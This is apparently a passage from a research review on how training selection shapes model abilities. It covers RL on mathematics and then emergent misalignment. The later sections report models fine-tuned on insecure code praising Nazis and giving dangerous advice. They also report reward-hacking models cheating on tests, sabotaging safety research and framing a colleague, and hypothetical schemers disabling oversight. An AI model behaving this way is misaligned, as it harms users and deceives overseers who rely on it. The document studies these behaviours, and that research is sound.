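In the force experiment, a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so neither the mass nor the full size of the force can be worked out from the planet's positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which leaves only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each visibly moves the other. It did no better, and the formula it produced had the force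 falling exponentially with distance.

The oracle comparison is less persuasive. It shows that the examples were enough for a learner that already had the masses and distances, but the transformer had to extract these from a list of positions.

Training choices may matter too. The researchers divided space into a grid with a spacing of about 0.014 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. In a week, the Sun's gravity bends the path of a planet at 1 AU by roughly one grid step. At 20 AU, a more typical distance in their data, bending the path by two steps takes about half a year. Gravity's effect is therefore barely detectable from one week to the next, and it is easier to predict the planet's position by fitting a curve to a long stretch of its orbit. Vafa and colleagues also tried continuous coordinates, but the grid gave better predictions.

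Neural networks can recover the law. Vafa and colleagues cite 2023 work in which Lemos and others did so from orbital data, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its architecture. This shows that the failure is specific to a particular combination of architecture, data and training, but not that prediction alone would recover the law, since the network was given much of the physics.

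Unlike the orbit network, large language models have read about gravity. In a small trial, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other moments were poor. All three could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked, so the trial suggests that knowing a law and recognising where it applies are separate abilities. But the trial covered only five solar systems, and all three models date from 2025 or earlier.

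People also fail on unusual inputs. McCoy and colleagues mention an experiment in which people who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. They expect people to make the owl mistake too, but to be much less affected by the size of a shift, though they did not test this.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that people and models find different problems difficult, and that this difference grows as models reason for longer. A simple predictor based on a model's internal activity before it answered forecast the model's failures better than the problems' difficulty for people did, although the predictor was less accurate for one model at higher reasoning settings.

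A model's wrong answer is still wrong if people make errors too, but the comparison matters because users judge a model by what they know of people. If a colleague can decode messages with shifts of 1 and 3, it is safe to assume she can decode one with a shift of 2. The same inference about GPT-4 would have been wrong 98% of the time.

### How far selection reaches

The training criterion predicted where these abilities would work. GPT-4 could decode the ciphers most common in its training text, and the Othello network kept track of what determines the next move. This supports one part of the argument from selection on its empirical reading, namely that an ability is more dependable in conditions like those in which selection acted on it, and that success there is weak evidence about other conditions.

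A system that fails these tests can still have a real ability. GPT-4 decoded half of the likely sentences at a shift of 13, which it could not have done by luck. The orbit network's forecasts are accurate, and an astronomer who only wants to know where a similar planet will be next year does not need the force. But it was wrong to infer a general rule from these successes.

The results also do not show that selection must act on each behaviour separately. OpenAI is unlikely to have trained o1-preview to form acronyms from second letters, yet the model did so almost perfectly. Training on other reasoning problems had apparently extended its abilities, though nobody outside OpenAI can be sure without access to the training data.

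On the normative reading, the owl example is like the swapped labels, since "own" was a mistake only because the user had asked for a decoded message.

Ordinary tests share the bias of the training text, which makes it hard to decide whether to rely on a model. A benchmark of encoded news sentences would have shown GPT-4 decoding a shift of 13 with 51% accuracy, but would not have revealed its 13% accuracy on improbable word sequences. A company that wants a model to copy part numbers or unfamiliar surnames has to test it on those.

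## Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems

Pre-training favours mathematical ability only as far as it helps to predict text. Reinforcement learning can select for that ability directly if a program rewards each solution whose final answer matches the known one. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This method comes close to what the argument from selection requires, because selection acts on the behaviour that people want to rely on. Researchers disagree about whether the training creates new abilities or only makes the model use existing ones more often.

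### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from its pre-trained model DeepSeek-V3-Base without giving it worked solutions to imitate. At each training step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions. DeepSeek rewarded a solution for a correct final answer, or for code that passed its tests. It gave a separate reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in marked places, but did not score the reasoning itself.

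What counts is how a solution's reward r compares with those of the other 15 solutions to the same question:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

Training makes a solution more likely if its advantage, A, is positive and less likely if A is negative. Leaving the format reward aside, if 4 of the 16 solutions are right, A is 1.73 for those four and −0.58 for the rest. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem. When the model solves a problem 2% of the time, all 16 attempts fail 72% of the time.

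Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. In one solution, an intermediate version of the model interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. This self-checking is emergent in the untrained-for sense, because training did not directly reward it. But it need not be a by-product, since checking that catches mistakes would earn more rewards.

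DeepSeek also reports that "wait" was nearly absent at first and became common only after step 8,000. But at step 8,200 the developers doubled the maximum length of a solution, and both length and accuracy jumped. That change probably made the rise of "wait" more sudden.

### Self-checking before reinforcement

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 competition problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from. They counted a solution as self-checking only if both a list of phrases and a second language model identified it. DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote "Aha" and "wait" and went back over its work, as did nearly all the other base models (models that have had only pre-training) they tested. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made self-checking more common rather than created it.

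The increase in reflective words may be partly due to longer solutions. On these problems, R1-Zero's correct solutions were about eight times as long as the base model's. If DeepSeek counted reflective words per solution, the model may not have checked itself more often per line than before, although solution length and reflective words were measured on different questions.

Self-checking is also a poor sign that an answer is right. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes checked itself, sampled 100 solutions to each, and compared those with and without self-checking. For nearly half of the questions, the solutions with self-checking were no more accurate. Checking may still help, because a model might check itself more often when it has already made a mistake.

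Liu and colleagues also found an unintended selection pressure. The usual training formula divides the update for each solution by the solution's length. A wrong answer of 2,000 tokens is therefore penalised half as much per token as a wrong answer of 1,000, which favours long wrong answers over short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed the division, wrong answers stopped growing steadily longer. Some of the length that looked like deeper thought may have been a by-product of the formula.

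### Behaviours the model needs beforehand

If reinforcement learning builds on what a model already does, models that start with different behaviours should respond differently to it. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They gave identical training to two models with 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2. Both started out poor at the game, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

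Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already showed four behaviours more often than Llama: checking results, abandoning an approach that fails, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on examples of these behaviours before reinforcement learning, it caught up with Qwen. Examples that ended in wrong answers worked just as well. Examples with empty reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left Llama at 30–35%, so extra text alone did not help.

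Training then selected among the behaviours. In the model that had seen examples of all four, it strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. This is good evidence that the starting behaviours matter, though it comes from one game and two small models. It is also evidence that selection alone has limits, because Llama without the examples went through the same selection and gained much less.

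### One attempt or a hundred

Accuracy on the first attempt cannot distinguish a model that has learned to solve new problems from one that has become more consistent on old ones. Researchers therefore also measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n.

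Suppose a base model solves problem A with probability 0.3 and problem B with probability 0.02. After reinforcement learning, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.

| Attempts | Base model on A | Base model on B | Base model, average | Reinforced model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The reinforced model is nearly three times as good on one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at seven attempts. The reinforced model is therefore better for a user who takes the first answer, but the base model is better if the user can recognise a right answer among a hundred.

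In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on six sets of mathematics problems, and ran similar comparisons on programming and on problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models caught up and overtook them as k grew. On one set, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

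They also followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as it trained on 2,000 problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Right on the first attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The models gained most of their reliability early in training and lost most of their range late. The early loss was inconsistent. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, all six produced models that solved slightly more of MATH500, an easier problem set, in 256 attempts than the base model did (96.4–97.4% against 96.2%). Their general claim that reinforcement learning narrows a model's range is therefore too strong for their own short runs.

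With large k, a model can also solve many problems by luck. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses per problem, the number of attempts Yue and colleagues used, would solve about 64% of the problems, or about 19 of the 30 in 2024. The reinforced model solved 19, and the base model solved those and four more. These totals alone are poor evidence of reasoning, although the researchers also read some of the solutions and found sound ones. The programming results are more convincing, because a program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck. Of about 50 programming problems, the reinforced model solved one that the base model had not, but failed to solve four that the base model had.

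Yue and colleagues went further and argued that the base model could already produce all the reinforced model's lines of reasoning. The base model assigned quite high probability to the reinforced model's solutions, but they measured this for only two problems. They also tested distillation, in which a small model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. Distillation raised pass@k at every k they tried, so the small model had room to learn more.

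### New abilities from old ones

One objection was that such training had been too short and too narrow. In 2025 Nvidia researchers argued in a paper on prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) that longer training on more varied tasks lets a model solve problems that its base model always fails. The run that Yue and colleagues tracked closely lasted 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, so it is weak evidence about very long training. But the range of problems the model could solve shrank as that run went on. Extra steps alone are evidently not enough, and the variety of tasks probably matters.

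Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, looked for new abilities in how a model combines skills it already has. They invented functions that alter strings of letters, so that the tasks could not have appeared in the model's pre-training data. The model first learned each function separately by predicting text. Reinforcement learning on single functions then made the model better at applying them, but did not teach it to apply one function to the result of another. Reinforcement learning on simple combinations did, and the model could then solve more complex combinations than it had practised. Yuan and colleagues also report that the skill carried over to a different task if the model knew that task's basic skills, and that training the model to predict the same data did not have this effect.

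They argue that pass@k makes reinforcement learning look like mere reordering only on tasks where the base model already does well after many attempts. This criticism is fair, because if the base model solves 96% of the problems in 256 attempts, only 4% remain to show whether training lets it solve new ones.

Other researchers have found it harder to teach models to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills but rarely solved problems that needed two of them together, and they scored close to zero on most problems that called for a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' finding. It reports that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chains of three to five problems only if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those examples,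 the model did not improve, although it could do each part separately. One possible reason is that the model failed all 16 attempts at each long chain, and this training gets no signal when every attempt at a problem has the same result.

Training on short chains of problems seems to help models solve longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) compares models trained by reinforcement learning on single mathematics problems with models trained on pairs, where solving the second problem requires the answer to the first. On chains of three, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 40% after training on single problems and 69% after training on pairs.

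Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains such gains by the fact that the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps, the same effect that made GPT-3's improvement in arithmetic look sudden. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it has less than a 1% chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 95%, the model succeeds on 36% of first attempts without having learned any new steps.

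The most direct evidence on range comes from following individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) starts with problems that the base model failed on all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but the model lost the ability to solve others, and these losses increasingly cancelled the gain. The base model may have failed some of the newly solved problems by chance, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. A second experiment mostly avoids this objection. When the researchers applied updates only to problems that the model had failed eight times out of eight, the trained model's total range on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

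*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Training mostly improves performance on easy problems. Learning hard ones can widen the range of problems a model solves, but it also makes the model forget some easy ones. The total range grows if the model forgets little, but severe forgetting hides the gains. This would explain why researchers who measure only the total disagree.

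### Random rewards

A model's accuracy can rise even if training didn't select for accuracy. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) took Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, and trained it with several rewards that had little or nothing to do with whether its answers were correct.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
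|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| An answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo, a model family with open training data, mostly gained little from the uninformative rewards or got worse, so something about Qwen must have made the difference. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen often wrote Python code in its reasoning, although it could not run it. Its solutions were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% when they didn't. During training, the share of solutions with code rose from 65% to over 90%, even with random rewards.

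The increase in code use explains only part of the gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, raising code use from 65% to 90% would have lifted overall accuracy from 49.4% to 57.6%, and using code every time would have lifted it to 60.9%. Training with the coin-toss reward raised it to about 71%, so the model must also have improved in some other way.

A later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, a rule that stops an update from changing a token's probability by too large a factor. If the limit is 20% either way, a token with probability 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, because a probability cannot be 1.08, but it can reach the lower limit of 0.72. For common tokens, clipping therefore removes some of the random penalties but none of the random rewards. The two no longer cancel, so the model becomes even more likely to write what it already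 tended to write.

It is still unclear why uninformative rewards improve Qwen's accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) sets the clipping explanation beside two others. One is that Qwen had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, and on an uncontaminated test only correct rewards brought stable gains. The other is that strong models in general improve this way. Some researchers have found gains outside the Qwen family and consider the clipping effect too small to account for them. Shao and colleagues' results on the 2025 AIME, which was written after the models' training data ended, somewhat support the idea that Qwen had seen the test. On that exam, uninformative rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage.

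A reward assigned by coin toss cannot select for right answers, so the improvement in these runs must have come from abilities the model learned in earlier training, which the algorithm brought out. Researchers should check that a random reward does not produce the same improvement before they credit it to selection.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Checking only the final answer leaves the reasoning unchecked. Yue and colleagues print a base model's solution to an AIME problem about 900 residents, of whom 195 own a diamond ring, 367 golf clubs, 562 a garden spade and all 900 a bag of candy hearts. Exactly 437 own two of these things and 234 own three. The question is how many own all four. The model eventually sets up the right equation,

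900 = (195 + 367 + 562 + 900) − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3X,

and reaches the right answer, 73. But it adds the four numbers to get 1,924 when the sum is 2,024, and it makes 437 + 2 × 234 equal to 805 when it is 905. The two mistakes cancel. Yue and colleagues present this as an example of correct reasoning. A reward for the final answer would have reinforced both mistakes along with the equation.

Their systematic checks were more reassuring but also lenient. They read each model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K word problems it had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the reinforced model to 23 of 25. This supports the claim that the models can solve these problems, but it does not show how often their right answers came from sound reasoning, which matters more to someone who relies on the reasoning.

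Rewarding correct answers selects indirectly for sound reasoning, because a sound method works on more problems than a lucky one. This selection is weak wherever a shortcut gives the same answers. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied a model with a billion parameters at 13 points during training. First-attempt accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They planted mistakes in solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well throughout training, scoring between 0.80 and 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model apparently got better at answering without getting better at representing what a mistake is. However, the gain in accuracy was so small that a large internal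 change would have been surprising.

Other unrewarded features can get worse. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single solution, making the solution hard to read. For the later model R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced programming performance in tests on a smaller model. Rewards can also favour unwanted behaviour. Formal proof checkers avoid part of this problem by verifying every step.

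### Reliability, range and correctness

Selection made these models much more reliable on the first attempt, but not consistently more capable. On the empirical reading, the gain in reliability is the clearest support so far for the argument from selection. Some working solutions disappeared because they were rare, much as in the invented example with problem B, and the training score did not reflect the loss. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends that developers report the final score along with any problems that the base model solved but the trained model no longer does.

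The results also suggest that unselected behaviour gives selection something to build on, not just errors to remove. Llama needed examples of checking and backtracking before rewards could improve it much, and the examples worked even when none of them contained a right answer.

The reward defines some answers as wrong, so on the normative reading this case seems easier than the swapped labels or the grammar rules. But that definition comes from mathematics. If the coin toss had decided the reward, 73 would have been rewarded no more often than any other number, but it would still have been the right answer to the problem about the residents.

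## Broad misconduct after fine-tuning on insecure code

Rewarding models for right answers changed how they did mathematics, and researchers mostly looked for changes there. But fine-tuning on one narrow task can also change a model's behaviour in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues reported an example in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2026. After they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, it began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice.

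A model is misaligned if it behaves in ways that its developers and users do not want. In these experiments, the word mostly refers to malicious or harmful answers. Emergent misalignment is misalignment that spreads from a narrow training task to unrelated subjects.

### The insecure-code experiment

The training set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not mention the flaw. Betley and colleagues saw the strongest effects in GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, and in one of the Qwen models. They asked the fine-tuned models open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" and what the model would do as ruler of the world.

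A second language model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold meant to exclude gibberish. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the result depends heavily on the questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is probably the better measure of how broad the misconduct was.

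Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. One used secure code in the answers to the same requests. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment. Since the model in the second control learned to produce exactly the same code, the misconduct seems to have come from what the code implied about an assistant that would supply insecure code without being asked to.

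The broad misconduct is emergent in the sense that the model was not trained for it, since the training set contained only programming tasks. It does not require a large model, and other researchers have produced it in one with half a billion parameters. It also differs from a greater willingness to help with harmful requests. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports no strong change on a standard test of such requests, although the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to harmless questions.

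A model's statements about dictators could not affect the training loss either, because no training example covered that subject. The misconduct must therefore have been a by-product of something that did affect the loss.

### Characters from the pre-training text

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for that cause. They first showed that training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects had the same effect as training on insecure code. When asked for ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice gave suggestions such as robbing a bank.

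The reasoning model o3-mini also developed broad misconduct when a grader rewarded wrong answers during reinforcement learning. Because a reward carries far less information than a written example, Wang and colleagues inferred that training was drawing on something the model already represented.

To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activity. The search went as follows:

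1. Train the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity while it processes pre-training text. This gave 2.1 million features.
2. Measure how active each feature is on the test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and keep the 1,000 features of most interest among those that became more active.
3. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activity to see whether it causes misconduct, and subtract it in the fine-tuned models to see whether the misconduct stops.
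4. Read the texts that activate the features with the strongest effects.

Of the ten features that stood out, the most powerful responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed them in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones in the main set the team compared.

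One explanation is that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. Some of these characters are more likely than a helpful assistant to write bad code or give bad advice, so strengthening them lowers the fine-tuning loss. This strengthens their other habits too, much as selecting mice for body size also changed their brain size.

Later work supports this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

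Nadaf identified a small set of persona directions in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. Adding them to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, while a random direction of the same size had no such effect. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. The blocking result is less convincing than it looks, because blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, which left it with nothing to generalise.

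### Reversal and failed replications

A little more training seemed to undo most of the damage. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 insecure programs and fine-tuned it on secure ones. After 35 steps of four examples each, misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing them to 0.5%, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Some other kinds of misconduct they tested for had also not returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

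Rao and colleagues found a possible flaw in evidence of this kind. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples appeared to repair the model and even to protect it against the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the second round made the model misaligned again. A superficial difference between two training sets can therefore look like a change of character. This does not refute the OpenAI result, which came from a different model and different data.

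The teaching control has not replicated in every model. Nadaf's Qwen model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the same code requested for teaching. The expected difference appeared in the first training step, but it was small. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) also revisited the control, using GPT-4.1. The model behaved well on the ordinary questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question was framed as material for a class. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%. A legitimate reason for the code therefore reduces the spread of misconduct in some models, but does not reliably prevent it.

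### Safety training after reward hacking

Betley and colleagues deliberately made their training set bad. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether ordinary commercial training could cause the same broad misconduct. Their paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, is about reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task, for example by passing a program's tests without solving the problem. Reward hacking is possible wherever the reward is an imperfect proxy for what developers want.

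The researchers gave a model information about reward hacks and then trained it by reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's programming tasks. It learned to cheat. It also cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research in tests unrelated to the rewarded tasks.

The developers then gave the model ordinary safety training, which rewards the answers that people prefer, on chat-like prompts. This comes close to a direct test of selection as a filter, because they were deliberately selecting against misconduct. Dubiński and colleagues report that misconduct fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task in several steps instead of just answering. A developer who tested the model only in conversation would have concluded that the filter had worked.

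It is less clear how often reward hacking leads to broad misconduct. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. When the prompt described the hacks, all four models learned to cheat, but the misconduct was inconsistent. In a second version, the models learned about the hacks from invented documents, and only two of the four learned to cheat. Their average misconduct across the tests was between 5.7% and 12.8%. Much of that came from one test in which the model could frame a human colleague, which one model did 65% of the time.

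In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They altered the tests for 103 programming problems so that honest solutions would fail, and misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat. Two other open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, learned to cheat on a more varied set of programming tasks and showed almost no broad misconduct. Both can become broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on bad examples, so the type of training seems to matter as well as the model. Reward hacking can evidently cause wider misconduct, but nobody can yet reliably predict when it will.

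### How the training prompt changes what spreads

If misconduct spreads because of what the training examples imply about the assistant, a different explanation for the examples should change the result. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested this by adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and removing it after training. The models still learned the narrow behaviour but showed much less broad misalignment. This may be because the instruction already makes bad code likely, so changing the assistant's character does less to improve the fit to the training examples.

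MacDiarmid and colleagues did something similar in reinforcement learning, telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but broad misconduct fell by 75–90%. Anthropic has said that it now uses the technique in training Claude. Jose and Stastny replicated the benefit, though they note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable improvement.

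Jose and Stastny then tried to get the same protection without changing the prompt. Before reinforcement learning, they trained their model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model seemed to accept this. It spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended that view when challenged, and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with misconduct scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Asking a model what it thinks of a behaviour is therefore a poor way to predict how training on that behaviour will affect it.

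A training prompt can also protect a model incompletely. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The fine-tuned model later gave misaligned answers under innocent instructions, such as to be direct and honest, which had no such effect on the original model. In another experiment, they suppressed an unwanted persona by training with an instruction to adopt unexpected characters. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters then brought the persona back in some runs.

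Anthropic's results may have been better because its model trained on its own outputs, as models do in reinforcement learning, and because it wrote out its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two features separately in models trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions, and repeated the training instruction in the test. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own outputs and 21.6% after training on another model's. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave them 3.1% of the time when its training data included the reasoning and 18.4% when it didn't. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so they only suggest why Anthropic's version worked better.

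### The behavioural selection model

In the insecure-code experiments, training on the same output could leave a model with different characters. In December 2025, AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a general way to think about this, called the behavioural selection model. Training acts on a model's behaviour and strengthens whatever internal process, or "cognitive pattern", produced the behaviour that scored well. To predict which patterns a finished model will have, they ask which ones would cause actions in training that make those same patterns most likely to be selected.

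Models with very different motivations can score equally well in training. One might seek reward for its own sake. Another, called a schemer, might have an unrelated long-term goal and score well only because this gets it deployed, where it will have more influence. A third might have a patchwork of narrower aims that happened to be rewarded in training, such as pleasing the user and making tests pass. All three would cheat on a programming test whenever cheating raised their score. Once deployed, a schemer might try to disable human oversight, while the patchwork model would be unlikely to pursue such an unfamiliar plan competently.

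A simplified calculation shows why more selection of the same kind does not help. Let wᵢ be the weight of pattern i, meaning how often it controls behaviour, and rᵢ the average reward it earns in training. If each round of selection multiplies a pattern's weight by its reward and rescales the total to 1, then

wᵢ′ = wᵢrᵢ / Σ wⱼrⱼ.

Two patterns with equal rewards keep the same ratio of weights, however many rounds there are.

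Suppose a model has three patterns of behaviour, with invented weights of 0.5 for misbehaving everywhere, 0.2 for misbehaving only in agentic tasks, and 0.3 for behaving well. The model then misbehaves 50% of the time in chat and 70% of the time in agentic tasks. Safety training in chat eliminates the first pattern. The other two produce identical behaviour in chat, so they keep their ratio and end with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The model no longer misbehaves in chat, but it still misbehaves 40% of the time in agentic tasks, and further training in chat will not reduce that. This resembles what Anthropic found, though it does not prove that Anthropic's model contained separate patterns.

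The model's proponents acknowledge that it leaves out the effect of an AI system's own reflection on its aims, as well as many of the specific ways motives can form. Oliver Habryka also pointed out the first omission, and reflection may turn out to matter more than selection. Much of human motivation comes from culture rather than from selection in our ancestors' environment, and the motives of AI systems may likewise change after training, particularly if the systems gain better memory and communicate more with one another.

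The model is also difficult to apply because, when several patterns earn the same reward, the outcome depends on their starting weights, which the model does not specify. The work on personas partly fills this gap by suggesting that characters familiar from pre-training text start with higher weights. That would explain why a language model trained on bad code becomes a cartoonish villain more readily than a polite assistant with one bad habit.

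### Which situations safety training covers

Betley and colleagues had already found that GPT-4o's misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the questions resembled programming tasks. Dubiński and colleagues found that common remedies can leave this kind of misconduct in place. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When asked to answer in Python code, it gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time, and a model trained on only 20% insecure code still did so 22.3% of the time.

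The cue for misaligned answers can be a topic as well as a format. In another training set, the fish recipes contained poison and all the others were safe. The resulting models answered ordinary questions well, but one of them gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Training on ordinary conversations reduced misconduct much more when it came after the insecure code than when the two were mixed. After 10,000 of these conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time, even with the programming cue. That was about ten times the rate without the cue, but the retraining had removed most of the misconduct in both settings. The paper's warning that such training can hide misalignment is therefore better supported for mixed data than for later retraining.

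*ContextLift* (2026) provides the best evidence that coverage is the problem. Mixing general safety examples into harmful fine-tuning data reduced misalignment to between 1.9% and 5.6%, but one sentence that hinted at the subject of the harmful data raised it to 18.9% for computer security, 41.9% for law and 58.2% for medicine. Using every safety example twice made almost no difference. The paper's method, also called ContextLift, puts contexts from the fine-tuning data into the safety examples. With it, an everyday mention of the subject led to misaligned answers at most 1.6% of the time. The models still gave bad advice when asked directly about the subject of their training, so the method contained the narrow behaviour but did not remove it.

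This complicates the empirical reading of the argument from selection. Anthropic's safety training acted on misconduct itself and removed it from chat. But the same kind of misconduct in a programming task can have a partly separate cause, which the training affected much less. As with GPT-4's ciphers, trust has to be limited to the situations that selection covered. Selection had also produced the misconduct, by rewarding cheating or favouring bad code.

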